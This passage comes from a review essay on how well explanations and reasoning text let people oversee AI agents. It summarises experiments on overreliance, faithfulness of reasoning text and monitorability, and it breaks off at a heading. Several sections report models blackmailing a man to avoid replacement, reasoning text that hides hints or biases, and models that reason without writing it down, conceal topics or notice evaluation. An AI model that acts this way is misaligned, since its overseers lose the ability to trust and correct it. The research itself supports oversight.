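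| Average per participant | Advice only | Dashboard | Set-question chat | Open chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 31% | 57% | 58% | 57% |
| Dropped a wrong answer when the AI was right | 35% | 50% | 60% | 48% |
| Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 11% |
| Final decisions correct | 62% | 65% | 67% | 63% |
| Minutes spent | 22 | 34 | 52 | 62 |

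People with any of the explanations followed the AI more often, including when it was wrong and they had been right. People using the open chat gave up correct answers for the AI's wrong ones most often, and reliably more often than people using the dashboard. The set-question chat was not reliably worse than the dashboard. Final decisions were about equally accurate in every group because the gains from good advice roughly cancelled the losses from bad advice. A fifth group used a version of the set-question chat that pointed them back to the facts behind their own first decision, but this made no reliable difference.

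The AI was wrong about only three applications, so each person had at most three chances to keep a right answer against its advice, and the percentages are rough. He and colleagues recruited the open-chat group separately, as a follow-up, so it may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to the chat. The dashboard was itself interactive, so the experiment compares interactive explanations only with each other and with no explanation. It can't show whether a one-shot explanation would have caused less overreliance.

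The set-question chat did not reliably improve ratings of understanding, predictability or trust compared with the dashboard, although the paper's abstract states that it improved understanding and trust. People who had either the chat or the dashboard rated the AI as more understandable and predictable than people who saw only the advice did.

For a more objective measure, the researchers asked participants which three facts had most influenced their own decisions, and compared these with the facts that had most influenced the AI. The open-chat group's answers matched the AI's facts less well than those of the other groups with explanations, even though its members looked more often at the ranking of facts that the measure used. But the measure doesn't separate understanding from agreement. Someone who knew which facts the AI used, but thought it was wrong to use them, would score badly.

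Participants who said the explanations had helped them understand the important facts were more likely to give up a right answer when the AI was wrong (the correlation between this rating and keeping the right answer was −0.29). He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth. That would fit, but people who trust machines more in general could also rate the explanations higher and defer to the AI more often.

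### Open conversation compared with reading

Two experiments compared open conversation with reading and reached opposite results. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) asked 42 people to predict how many bicycles a rental service would hire out in a given hour. They had help from a program that the researchers had deliberately trained on too little data, so it made some implausible predictions, such as higher demand in strong wind. During practice, everyone saw charts of how the weather, the time and other facts affected the program's predictions, and then saw the true number of rentals. One group could also ask a chatbot about the charts, while the other had a page of written questions and answers covering what people had asked in earlier trials.

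Both kinds of help then disappeared for the test:

- On questions about how the program worked, the chatbot group got 50% right and the reading group 47%, compared with 20% for guessing.
- On questions about where the program went wrong, the scores were 34% and 31%, compared with 17% for guessing.
- Their own rental predictions were off by about 101 and 98 bicycles on average. The program was off by 121.

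None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. Kruschel and colleagues argue that a much larger sample probably wouldn't make them significant, because the differences they saw were small. But with so few people, the results on questions about how the program worked are compatible with anything from a 9-point advantage for reading to a 15-point advantage for conversation. Participants made only modest use of the help, so the experiment mostly compares having access to a chatbot with having access to a page of answers. The researchers call these results preliminary and plan a full study.

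Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, tested 60 people twice. Participants saw explanations, usually highlighted areas of the picture, from three programs that label photographs. All three programs gave the same labels for the pictures shown, and participants had to choose the program that would be most accurate on new pictures. Between the tests, 20 people discussed an explanation with a chatbot the researchers had trained for this purpose, 20 talked to the same chatbot without the extra training, and 20 spent 15 minutes rereading the explanation.

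Averaged over four kinds of explanation, the readers' share of correct choices barely changed, from 45% to 47%. With the untrained chatbot, the share rose from 46% to 54%, and with the trained one from 46% to 67%. Self-rated understanding, on a scale from 1 to 7, stayed at about 4.1 among the readers but rose from 3.9 to 4.7 with the untrained chatbot and from 3.9 to 5.2 with the trained one. Trust in the explanations also rose most with the trained chatbot.

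The benefit may come from extra information more than from conversation. People asked the chatbots things like "What is a deep learning model?" and what the colours in a picture meant, while the readers could only look at the same page again. A fairer comparison would have given the readers written answers to the most common questions, as Kruschel and colleagues did. The experiment also had only five people for each combination of explanation and activity. The researchers chose pictures for which the better programs had more sensible explanations, so a participant could do well by learning one simple rule.

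People also felt they understood noticeably more after talking to the untrained chatbot, which was often wrong. Three annotators checked 30 answers from each chatbot and judged about 72% of the untrained chatbot's answers to be factually correct, compared with about 83% for the trained one. Both chatbots were versions of LLaVa-1.5, a small model that is now long out of date, and current models would make fewer such mistakes. But a reviewer who needs to ask a coding agent basic questions about an unfamiliar system, like these participants, usually can't tell whether the answers are right.

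### Correcting misreadings

An AI can answer every question correctly and still not correct a person's misreading. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, found this when they interviewed nine people about an AI that scores applications for a higher credit card limit. One explanation was a chart showing how much each fact about the applicant had raised or lowered the score. Another was a set of curves showing how the score would change if one fact changed and the others stayed the same.

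The interviewees mostly understood what each explanation showed, but they also made assumptions about how it worked and used them to draw conclusions it didn't support. One saw in the chart that three facts had counted against the applicant and wrongly concluded that the applicant should increase all three. The chart describes only the current values, not what happens when they change. All nine also tried to tell from the curves which fact had mattered most. The payment reviewer makes the same kind of mistake by assuming that an explanation of the software's repeats also covers customers who press "pay" twice.

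More information did not reliably correct these misreadings. When the interviewees saw all the explanations together in a dashboard, they often kept to the one they liked and treated the others as confirmation. They then used a chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation. Misreadings often persisted because the chatbot never told people that the original explanation could not support their conclusion. One interviewee, after reading the correct chart, still insisted on using the curves to rank the facts.

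The researchers then built a chatbot called the Explanation Navigator, which works in four steps:

1. It identifies what the user's question is trying to find out.
2. It checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer this, using notes that the researchers wrote about the purpose, construction and limits of each kind of explanation.
3. If the explanation can't answer the question, the chatbot tells the user so and gives the reason.
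4. It shows another explanation that can answer the question, and explains why that one is suitable.

Suppose the reviewer of the payment change asks how many customers will still pay twice. A chatbot of this kind would first point out that the question can't be answered from the explanation, which covers only charges the software repeats. It would then show what happens on the test system when a customer presses "pay" twice.

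Xuan and colleagues tested the Navigator with 316 people online. Each person studied either the chart or the curves for two applicants. Some had only the explanation and a short note on what it showed. Others used either the full Navigator or a version of the chatbot that stopped after step 3, and had to ask at least five questions about each applicant. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. The correct answer to six of the ten was "cannot tell from this explanation".

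| Share of questions answered correctly | Explanation only | Limits explained | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart, answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Chart, unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves, unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

People with the Navigator improved on both answerable and unanswerable questions, so it did more than make them cautious. Always answering "cannot tell" would have made them right on every unanswerable question but wrong on every answerable one. The Navigator also did better than the limited version, although people spent about the same time on the study with each, so time alone doesn't explain its advantage. Xuan and colleagues suggest that seeing an explanation that does answer the question helps people notice the limits of the one that doesn't.

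People with only the explanation spent about ten minutes on the study and those with a chatbot spent 16, so some of the gap between the groups may come from extra time and practice. The main experiment also had no group with an ordinary chatbot that answered questions without correcting anyone. The evidence that such a chatbot isn't enough comes only from the nine interviews.

The test also favoured the Navigator. The researchers' notes on each explanation included misreadings from the interviews, and the test asked about largely the same things. This is close to teaching to the test, which Armstrong's random exam tries to prevent. The experiment shows that a chatbot can correct misreadings that its designers expect. Each code change has its own limits, so a person or the coding agent would have to write new notes for it, and an agent that had missed the double-press problem would leave it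 out of the notes.

Participants found the explanations about equally easy to understand with and without the Navigator. People who saw only the curves failed to recognise more than four fifths of the questions that the curves couldn't answer, yet they rated the curves almost as easy to understand as people who had learned their limits did. People who had only heard about the chart's limits rated it as less detailed than those who had heard nothing about them. A company that judged its explanations by such ratings might remove the warnings that helped.

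The Navigator comes closest to what dialogue theory requires, but it detects a misreading only when the user's question reveals it. It doesn't ask users what they have understood or check whether a correction worked. Participants had to ask questions, but a payment reviewer who thinks the matter is settled would ask none.

### Why the results disagree

The table compares the experiments that tested understanding.

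| Study | Design | Kind of interaction | Tested understanding | Felt understanding | Reliance on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 125 people; plain text or one of three displays | Stepping through | Better at finding planted errors | Highest with the graph | Not measured separately |
| Felder and colleagues | 18 people; raw text and two displays | Stepping through | Better | Less effort | Not measured |
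| Mindlin and colleagues | 107 people analysed; report or questions | Set questions | Better on the final test | No difference | Not measured |
| He and colleagues | 306 people; advice only, dashboard or chat | Set questions; open conversation | Set questions no better than the dashboard; open chat worse | No reliable difference | More overreliance with every explanation, most with open chat |
| Kruschel and colleagues | 42 people; written answers or chatbot | Open conversation | No reliable difference | Not reported | Not reported |
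| Zhang and colleagues | 60 people; rereading or one of two chatbots | Open conversation | Better | Higher | Trust rose; reliance not measured |
| Xuan and colleagues | 316 people; explanation only or one of two chatbots | Correction of misreadings | Better, especially at recognising limits | No difference in ease | Not measured |

Much of the disagreement between studies of open conversation probably comes from how many of the readers' questions had already been answered. Conversation helped a great deal in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, where readers had no answers to their questions. It brought no measurable benefit in Kruschel and colleagues' experiment, because the text already answered the questions people were likely to ask. Similarly, research on tutoring found that tutors helped most when the text was too advanced for the student. If a coding agent's description already answers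 the reviewer's likely questions, a chat may add little.

Both of Mindlin and colleagues' groups had access to the same content, so their result needs a different explanation. Choosing a question may make people think about what they don't know, or it may break a long report into manageable pieces. Testing a report that revealed one answer at a time, in a fixed order, would distinguish between these possibilities.

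Results also depend on the task. The studies by Zhou, Mindlin, Zhang, Xuan and their colleagues all used tasks that people could do well only by paying attention to the explanation or to what they had learned from it. In the study by He and colleagues, participants could skip the explanation and accept the advice, as overseers often can. Buçinca and colleagues found a similar gap between predicting an AI and making decisions with its help. Better scores on a test of understanding therefore don't guarantee that an overseer will reject bad work.

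Unlike a coding agent explaining its own changes, all the chatbots in these experiments explained a separate, fairly simple program. In He and colleagues' open chat and in the Navigator, established software calculated the explanations, and the language model mainly chose between them and put them into words. No such software supplies the reason when a coding agent explains why it made a change, so conversation could help a reviewer understand an account that is false.

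### The missing experiment

No experiment has yet compared one-shot and interactive explanations of a current model's own work while testing both what overseers understand and which work they approve. Such an experiment could give reviewers code changes from an agent and one of four kinds of explanation:

- a written description;
- the same description and a transcript of another reviewer's conversation with the agent;
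- the description and an open conversation with the agent;
- the same conversation, in which the agent also asks the reviewer to predict what the change will do in a new case, and corrects mistakes.

The group with transcripts gets the extra information from a conversation without taking part, like the overhearers in the tangram experiments. If these reviewers do as well as those who talk to the agent, the information matters more than the interaction. If reviewers do better when the agent asks them for predictions than when it only answers questions, the benefit comes from the agent checking their understanding.

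Each reviewer would then predict the results of test cases the agent had not seen, rate their own understanding, and decide whether to approve the change. Most changes should be sound, as in ordinary work, but enough must be faulty to measure how often reviewers approve the faulty ones.

The groups would need to be larger than in most of the experiments above. Kruschel and colleagues' results imply that scores on a short test of understanding vary between people with a standard deviation of roughly 20 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

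2 × (2.8 × 20/10)² ≈ 63 people

That makes about 250 reviewers for four groups, which is feasible but expensive if they are professional developers.

Some of the agent's explanations should also be false in ways the researchers know. In the payment case, the agent would tell reviewers that every new charge gets its own reference number, when the code actually builds the number from the card and the amount. Reviewers who questioned the agent might discover the contradiction. Or they might come to understand the false account better and approve the faulty change more often than people who had only read the description.

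## Experiments that alter the model's reasoning text

Researchers who plant a false explanation know that it is false, but an overseer reading a model's own explanation can understand every sentence and still not know whether it matches what the model did. To look for evidence of a match, some researchers alter the reasoning text, for instance by deleting a sentence, and check whether the model then writes something different.

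### Whether readers can tell which steps mattered

Levy and colleagues designed a test in which readers pick the earlier step in a reasoning text whose removal would change a later step. At least one other step must separate the two, because a model writes its latest step again if that step is removed.

DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model, Qwen-3, produced the reasoning texts while solving 15 primary-school arithmetic problems. Eighty people with university degrees and English as their first language each answered 50 questions, and the best scorers earned a bonus. They spent an average of 52 seconds on each question and got 29% right on average, a chance-corrected score of only 0.05. Individual results ranged from 12% to 48%. People with a scientific or technical education did no better than others, and neither did those who already knew about reasoning text. Taking longer over a question didn't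 help either.

The average combines very different results for the two models. Participants got 37.8% right on R1's texts and 20.9% on Qwen's, which is worse than guessing. They seem to have followed clues that sometimes helped with R1 but misled them with Qwen. The statistical test allowed for differences between participants but not between questions, so the gap may partly reflect which questions the researchers happened to choose for each model.

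Agreement among participants was also a poor guide to the correct answer. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, and it was right on ten of these questions (40%). The paper's abstract gives 42%, but this must be an error, since it would mean ten and a half questions, and the introduction, results and summary all give 40%. Someone guessing would get ten or more of the 25 right about 7% of the time. Two reviewers who agree on what led to what in an agent's log may simply share a misreading.

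### What the influential steps looked like

In the example about James's sprints, the influential step is a filler phrase, "Hmm, let me break this down step by step". A reader who follows the arithmetic has no reason to pick it as influential, because it contains no information about James. The model could reach the right answer, 3 × 3 × 60 = 540 metres, with or without the phrase. The test measures the phrase's effect only on the next sentence, so it can't show whether the phrase affected the answer.

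In another question, R1 calculates the price of 16 glasses with a discount on every second one. After reaching a total of $64, it writes "Wait, is that right?" This sentence depended on the first words of the text, "Okay, let's see." When the researchers deleted those words, the model went straight to its conclusion. Most participants thought the sentence depended on the step that calculates the discounted price. An overseer might well care whether a model stops to check its work, but would probably not look for the cause in its opening phrase.

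Participants did better when one step set up an obvious calculation. For example, most saw that "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4" depended on "Let me calculate 25% of 16."

### What deleting a step can and can't measure

These examples also raise doubts about the method. With random variation turned off, a model always writes the continuation to which it assigns the highest probability. If two continuations are almost equally probable, a trivial change in wording can change which one it writes. Levy and colleagues' method would then record a dependence, but most people who ask why a model reached an answer want to know about a more robust one.

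Repeated information can hide a real dependence. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep and Charleston has four times as many. Qwen writes "4 multiplied by 20", and most participants traced this to an earlier step stating that Charleston has four times as many sheep. Deleting that step changed nothing, but Qwen had repeated the same fact in the sentence just before the multiplication. According to the test, the influential step was "Seattle has 20 sheep", even though that number also remained in the question and in another step. The test therefore seems to detect which sentence influenced the model's next sentence rather than which facts the calculation used. Participants who chose the factor of four were marked wrong even though they had a reasonable idea of the calculation.

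The problems were also so easy that the models may not have needed to write out their reasoning. The models solved all 15, and the researchers didn't check whether they could have done so without reasoning text. If they could, the connections between sentences in that text may reveal little about how the models got their answers.

Levy and colleagues present the test as a necessary condition for understanding a model through its reasoning text. They argue that readers who are wrong about which steps led to which can't tell what strategy the model followed, and that any further conclusion rests on that mistake. Passing the test would not be enough to show understanding, since a text can leave things out. They also consider the test lenient, because finding one dependence is easier than finding all of them.

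The argument holds for anyone who wants to reconstruct the model's work sentence by sentence, but many overseers need less detail than that. The payment reviewer, for example, needs to know whether the agent found the cause of the double charges or tried edits until a test passed. A reasoning text could show this even to a reader who doesn't know what "Okay, let's see" contributed.

### When the model needs its reasoning text

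Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, dealt with two of these weaknesses. They used harder mathematics problems and kept only those that a model solved with its reasoning text but failed in at least four of five attempts without it. They also measured the effect on the final answer instead of the next sentence. A set of steps counts as sufficient if the model, given only those steps, answers correctly in at least four of five attempts:

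sufficiency = (correct answers) / (attempts) ≥ 0.8

The researchers first cut off everything after the point where the model could give the right answer, so the steps they removed later were not just final checks. They then removed steps one at a time, as long as the rest were still sufficient and still read like something the model might write. On average, 18% to 31% of the steps remained, depending on the model and the problems.

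A strong model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then read the texts and classified each step as important or removable. It was right at most 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When Gemini ranked the steps and the researchers tried removing the lowest-ranked ones first, more steps remained at the end than when they tried removals in random order. This happened with all five models studied and both sets of problems.

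Small programs called probes did much better. A probe learns to predict something from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Probes identified important steps at least 80% of the time, even before the model had written the steps that would build on them. They may have had some advantage, because the researchers had used internal signals to label steps as important. To check for this, the researchers repeated the test with other labels.

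No people took part, so the experiment doesn't directly confirm the 29% result. But it makes that result harder to attribute to easy problems, since a capable reader also struggled when the text was necessary. The models contained information about which steps mattered, but reading the text didn't reveal it. Nikankin and colleagues didn't ask the models which steps had mattered, so it's unclear whether a model could have told an overseer.

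*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) uses an analogy to suggest how a text can be necessary for an answer without explaining it. Someone has to solve a problem on a whiteboard, but they lose all memory every ten seconds and can add only one word each time. They would write whatever helps them continue. Much of the calculation would never reach the board, and some of the notes might make sense only to them. A language model works under a similar constraint, because it produces its text piece by piece and can use only the text so far.

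The paper also gives the example of a program that calculates the Catalan numbers, a sequence used in counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The program calculates each number from those before it, so it needs the earlier ones to reach 42, but they don't show the rule it applied. A program could even store every number with 10 added, as 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and subtract the 10 whenever it uses them. A reader would then misread every entry. The example shows that useful notes can mislead, but it doesn't show how often models write in such a private code.

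### Stated reasons compared with measured causes

Another drawback of deleting a sentence is that the model may repeat the idea later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore let the model rewrite everything after the change many times and compared the range of outcomes. They used this method on a test scenario where a model can blackmail a man by threatening to expose his affair. Some of the reasoning texts contain an apparent motive, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations."

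The researchers collected 20 texts that led to blackmail from each of four models. They restarted the model 100 times at each sentence and repeated the removal whenever the same idea came back. The effect of a sentence is the difference between the outcomes with and without its content:

effect = *D*(outcomes without the content ‖ outcomes with the sentence)

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It equals 0 if they are identical.

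Statements about survival were the easiest to eliminate, disappearing for good after about one to four removals. Their effect on the outcome was about 0.001 to 0.003. If blackmail and its alternative were equally likely initially, an effect of 0.002 would shift the probability of blackmail by about three percentage points. Sentences that laid out a plan, such as what to write to the man, had a larger effect.

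Macar and colleagues found that writing the sentence "my survival takes precedence" made little difference to the model's decision to blackmail. They suggest that such sentences work more like justifications added to a decision, although most people reading this one would conclude that they had found the reason for the blackmail. Some tendency towards self-preservation could still have shaped the decision without appearing in the text, and an overseer can't rule that out by deleting words from it.

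The choice of replacement text also affects the results. The researchers tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concerns. Handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the next few lines in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.4% for sentences the model had produced itself at that point. Models often ignored or quickly overrode text that didn't fit. Levy and colleagues' deletions may have a similar flaw, because the remaining steps can form a text the model would never have written.

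Other experiments also changed the reasoning and let the model continue, and they too show how repetitive reasoning texts are. *Thought Anchors* (2025) found that when a model rewrites a calculation, it usually produces another calculation, because the preceding text leaves little choice. Rewritten plans vary more. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) replaced steps with faulty ones and found that models often recovered and reached the right answer, though it tested only ten questions this way. A reviewer who finds a mistake in an agent's reasoning therefore can't assume that the mistake affected the result.

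### Influences that the text leaves out

A reasoning text can also omit what influenced the answer. Macar and colleagues gave a small version of R1 multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They found 40 questions on which the hint made the model at least ten percentage points more likely to choose that answer. For each question, they picked one reasoning text that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the professor.

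They then copied the opening sentences of that text into a new prompt without the hint and had the model finish the text 100 times. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model chose the professor's answer. The rate usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. When influenced by a hint, the model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often, so it may have reconsidered less.

Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. It is a problem for overseers because each sentence can look acceptable while the bias lies in what the model recalled, stressed or left unquestioned. Suppose the developer who assigns the payment task adds, "I think it's the late bank replies." The agent could then collect evidence for that explanation without mentioning the developer's remark or considering that customers might press "pay" twice. The diagnosis would look independent to the reviewer.

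The researchers selected texts that left out the hint, so their experiment shows how a hidden influence works but not how often such omissions occur. The rate probably depends heavily on the kind of influence. When models judge job applicants, for example, a name that suggests a particular gender or ethnicity can change the decision, and Macar and colleagues report that the reasoning text almost never mentions this.

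### Legibility and coverage

Because nobody can read a model's internal computation directly, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed measuring something easier. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, score reasoning texts from 0 to 4 on two scales. Legibility is whether the person who asked the question could follow the text. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning that this person would need to reach the model's answer. Their instructions to the rater include examples for a triangle with short sides of 3 and 4:

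| Reasoning text | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Pythagorean theorem and full calculation, in English | 4 | 4 |
| The same in German, after a question in English | 0 | 4 |
| "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5." | 4 | 2 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 |

An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the texts. To check its scoring, the researchers deliberately damaged good texts. As expected, encoding the words lowered the legibility score, and removing important steps lowered the coverage score. They then used Gemini to score five models from 2025 on difficult questions in science, mathematics and abstract puzzles. Average legibility ranged from 97% to almost 100% of the maximum score, and average coverage from 95% to 99%. Gemini also flagged that Qwen3 sometimes seemed to guess at a crucial step and hide the guess, and that R1 occasionally switched to Chinese.

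These high scores come from favourable cases. The researchers included only questions that the models had answered correctly, because confused texts from failed attempts would have made it hard to separate clarity from ability. But overseers mostly need help with the failures. Also, no people read the texts. The rater gave R1 99% for legibility, whereas people in Bhambri and colleagues' experiment had found R1's reasoning text the hardest to follow of four kinds.

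Emmons and colleagues state that neither scale measures faithfulness. Coverage measures whether the text contains reasoning that leads to the answer, but the model may have reached the answer another way. If the payment agent found its edit by trial and error and then wrote a clear and complete account of late bank replies, that account could get full marks on both scales.

The scores are more useful as an early warning. Emmons and colleagues argue that a model has to write down its reasoning when a task is hard enough, so a drop in coverage on hard tasks would suggest that the model has begun to do more of its reasoning without writing it down. They advise developers not to train models on the scores, since a model could learn to score well without becoming more transparent.

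### Letting a weaker model continue the reasoning

A rater's opinion that a text is clear resembles a reader's "makes sense". Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, used a test that demands more. They gave a weaker model the beginning of a stronger model's reasoning text and let it finish the problem. If the text shows its work, longer and longer beginnings should help the weaker model more and more. The score is the weaker model's average accuracy over all lengths:

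score = average over *x* of (accuracy with the first *x*% of the steps)

Suppose the weaker model solves 20% of the problems with the first quarter of the text, 40% with half, 70% with three quarters and 90% with all of it. The score is 55%. A text that jumps to the answer at the end would score much lower, even if the weaker model solved every problem with the full text.

The researchers applied this to 84,396 reasoning texts from 12 openly available models, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles from the American law school admission test. They used only problems that all 12 had solved. The weaker models were the small models Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, and the ranking of the 12 was much the same with either one.

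More accurate models tended to score modestly lower, with a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and the score. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, came 11th, but the third most accurate, Kimi-K2-Thinking, came first, and the fourth, R1, came third. These results don't support the general claim in the paper's abstract that the best-performing models rank lowest. The models that wrote the most concise texts mostly did poorly, although length alone didn't explain the ranking.

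GPT-OSS-120B's results depend heavily on the measure used. Emmons and colleagues' rater gave its reasoning more than 99% for legibility and nearly 97% for coverage, but in another study weaker models got little use out of its reasoning compared with that of most other models. The two studies used different questions, but a likely explanation is that a strong rater fills in gaps without noticing, as an expert reviewer might. A company that wants junior reviewers to follow an agent's reasoning shouldn't rely on a stronger model to judge whether it is clear.

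Clark and Schaefer call continuing someone's reasoning a demonstration, and it is better evidence of understanding than saying that one has understood. But it isn't evidence that the text is faithful, because a weaker model can finish a clear derivation that the stronger model never relied on. Because every text led to a correct answer, the ranking also can't show which models' mistakes a weaker reader would catch. In a separate analysis, the score helped predict how well weak models could verify reasoning in mathematics and logic, but it helped less when the reasoning depended on facts.

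### Newer models write down less of what they do

All of these measurements used models that are now old, and the situation has since got worse for overseers. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before their release, defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence (*Technical primer*, 2026). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

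One of these properties is the need to write reasoning down. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing any steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The models AISI had tested before could only solve problems of up to about six minutes this way. This undermines the main reason for trusting reasoning text on hard tasks, because models can do more and more tasks without writing anything. Fixing the payment system might be one of those tasks, in which case the agent's reasoning text could be a by-product of the work, even if it reads like a careful investigation.

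AISI found that recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning text when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Because AISI gave the models explicit instructions, its results don't show how often they do this in ordinary use. Models may also notice that someone is watching. In 96% of the runs in one test before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told about a monitor. If a model knows its reasoning will be read, that reasoning is weaker evidence of what the model would do unobserved.

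Developers report the same trend. Google DeepMind has acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions, according to 凤凰网. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, September 2026) reported that safety researchers thought GPT-6 Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that some changes in a model's design improve its ability to reason without writing, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase its control over what it writes. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning text as they grow more capable.

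AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to conceal or takes long reasoning to carry out, though it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. Reasoning text that openly describes a forbidden plan gives an overseer good grounds to step in, but text that describes nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence that the model is behaving well.

### How a shared account can be false

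A reviewer who discusses the full reasoning text with the payment agent may still not learn that the agent found its fix by trial and error, because the agent can answer every question from that same text.

A developer with access to the agent and its reasoning text could check the account the way Macar and colleagues checked the blackmail texts. The developer would restart the agent 100 times from just before it first blames late bank replies, and remove that idea whenever it came back. If the agent built the reference number from the card and the amount in 92 of 100 runs with the idea and 90 without it, the stated reason had almost no influence on the edit. If removing the idea reduced the count from 92 to 15, the explanation would have support, at least on that point.

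Most overseers can't run such a check because Anthropic and OpenAI don't give customers the raw reasoning text, and customers can't alter and rerun a summary written by another model. Customers' reviewers can test the code and compare the agent's account with its log. But an overseer and a model can ground an explanation perfectly and still share a false account of the agent's reasons, and their conversation would read the same if the account were true.

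## Evidence from real use: chats, code and proofs

In real use, researchers can only look for signs of understanding in what people and models write, such as a clarifying question or a simpler version of a proof. Unlike in a laboratory study, nobody has planted a false explanation or decided in advance what the user should understand.

### Clarifying questions in chats

Two studies counted how often language models do what people do to check that they have understood each other. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) used 100 recorded conversations between people from each of three collections, in which one person taught English, gave emotional support or asked for a charitable donation. At each of this person's turns, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write the next message. GPT-4 then counted three signs of grounding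 in the person's messages and in GPT-3.5's: follow-up questions that ask for more information, clarifying questions about something already said, and messages that only acknowledge, such as "I see".

In one conversation, a student describes themselves to the teacher as the leader of their class, "like the president or mayor". The teacher asks whether that means a head girl. GPT-3.5 instead generates the comment that being the leader is a big responsibility.

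| Share of messages, person / GPT-3.5 | Emotional support | Teaching | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up questions | 27.9% / 10.8% | 12.0% / 11.6% | 8.2% / 1.7% |
| Acknowledgements | 12.9% / 1.1% | 16.6% / 5.7% | 6.1% / 1.8% |
| Clarifying questions | 3.1% / 0% | 3.8% / 0.6% | 0.3% / 0% |

The paper's main finding is that GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5% less likely than people's to contain these signs. That figure seems to be the average of three reductions, including 64% for follow-up questions. But the table's reductions for follow-up questions average only 48%, because GPT-3.5 asked almost as many of these questions as the English teachers did. GPT-3.5 hardly ever asked clarifying questions, but people rarely did either, asking them in fewer than 4% of their messages.

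The researchers also measured whether GPT-3.5 asked questions at the same points as the person, using a score that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The score averaged 0.11 for follow-up questions and almost exactly 0 for clarifying questions. A prompt designed to close the gap raised follow-up questions in the support conversations to 42% of messages, well above the human rate, but agreement about when to ask them rose only from 0.12 to 0.26. Similarly, if a developer tells a coding agent to ask more questions, it may ask many without asking about customers who press "pay" twice.

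The second study, *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025), analysed people's chats with models in logs from Microsoft's Bing Chat and in WildChat, a collection whose users shared their chats in return for free access to OpenAI's models. It compared these with MultiWOZ, a collection in which a person played the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labelled the messages, and its labels agreed reasonably well with the researchers' own on a small sample.

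| | Assistant is a model | Assistant is a person |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages that clarify | 6% | 3% |
| Assistant's messages that clarify | 2% | 2% |
| User's messages that correct the assistant or reword a request | 23% | 7% |
| Assistant's messages that answer more than the user asked | 45% | 5% |
| User's follow-up questions for each one by the assistant | 15.6 | 1.7 |

According to the paper's abstract, models were three times less likely than humans to start a clarification, but the humans in that comparison were the models' own users. People who played the assistant clarified in 2% of their messages, the same rate as the models, so the study gives little reason to think that a human assistant would have clarified more often.

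The larger difference is that in almost half of their messages, models answered more than the user had asked. When it is unclear which of three things a user wants, a model can write about all three in seconds, but the user then has to find the relevant part.

The models also produced many acknowledgements, for instance by repeating a request before carrying it out. Shaikh and colleagues warn that these give a false sense of understanding. *Grounding Gaps* had found too few acknowledgements, but it counted them only when the message contained nothing else.

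Users' corrections, rewordings and restarts tended to come in succession. In WildChat, they made up 12% of users' first messages, but 30% of the messages that came right after another correction, rewording or restart. In Bing Chat, the share rose from 8% to 32%. Early misunderstandings may cause later ones, but a difficult request would also produce several corrections in a row even if no misunderstanding caused the next.

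A correction appears in a log only if the user noticed that something was wrong, so the 23% doesn't measure how often users misunderstood models. Users may also have corrected models more than human assistants because the tasks were different, or because correcting a machine feels less rude.

### A benchmark for asking at the right time

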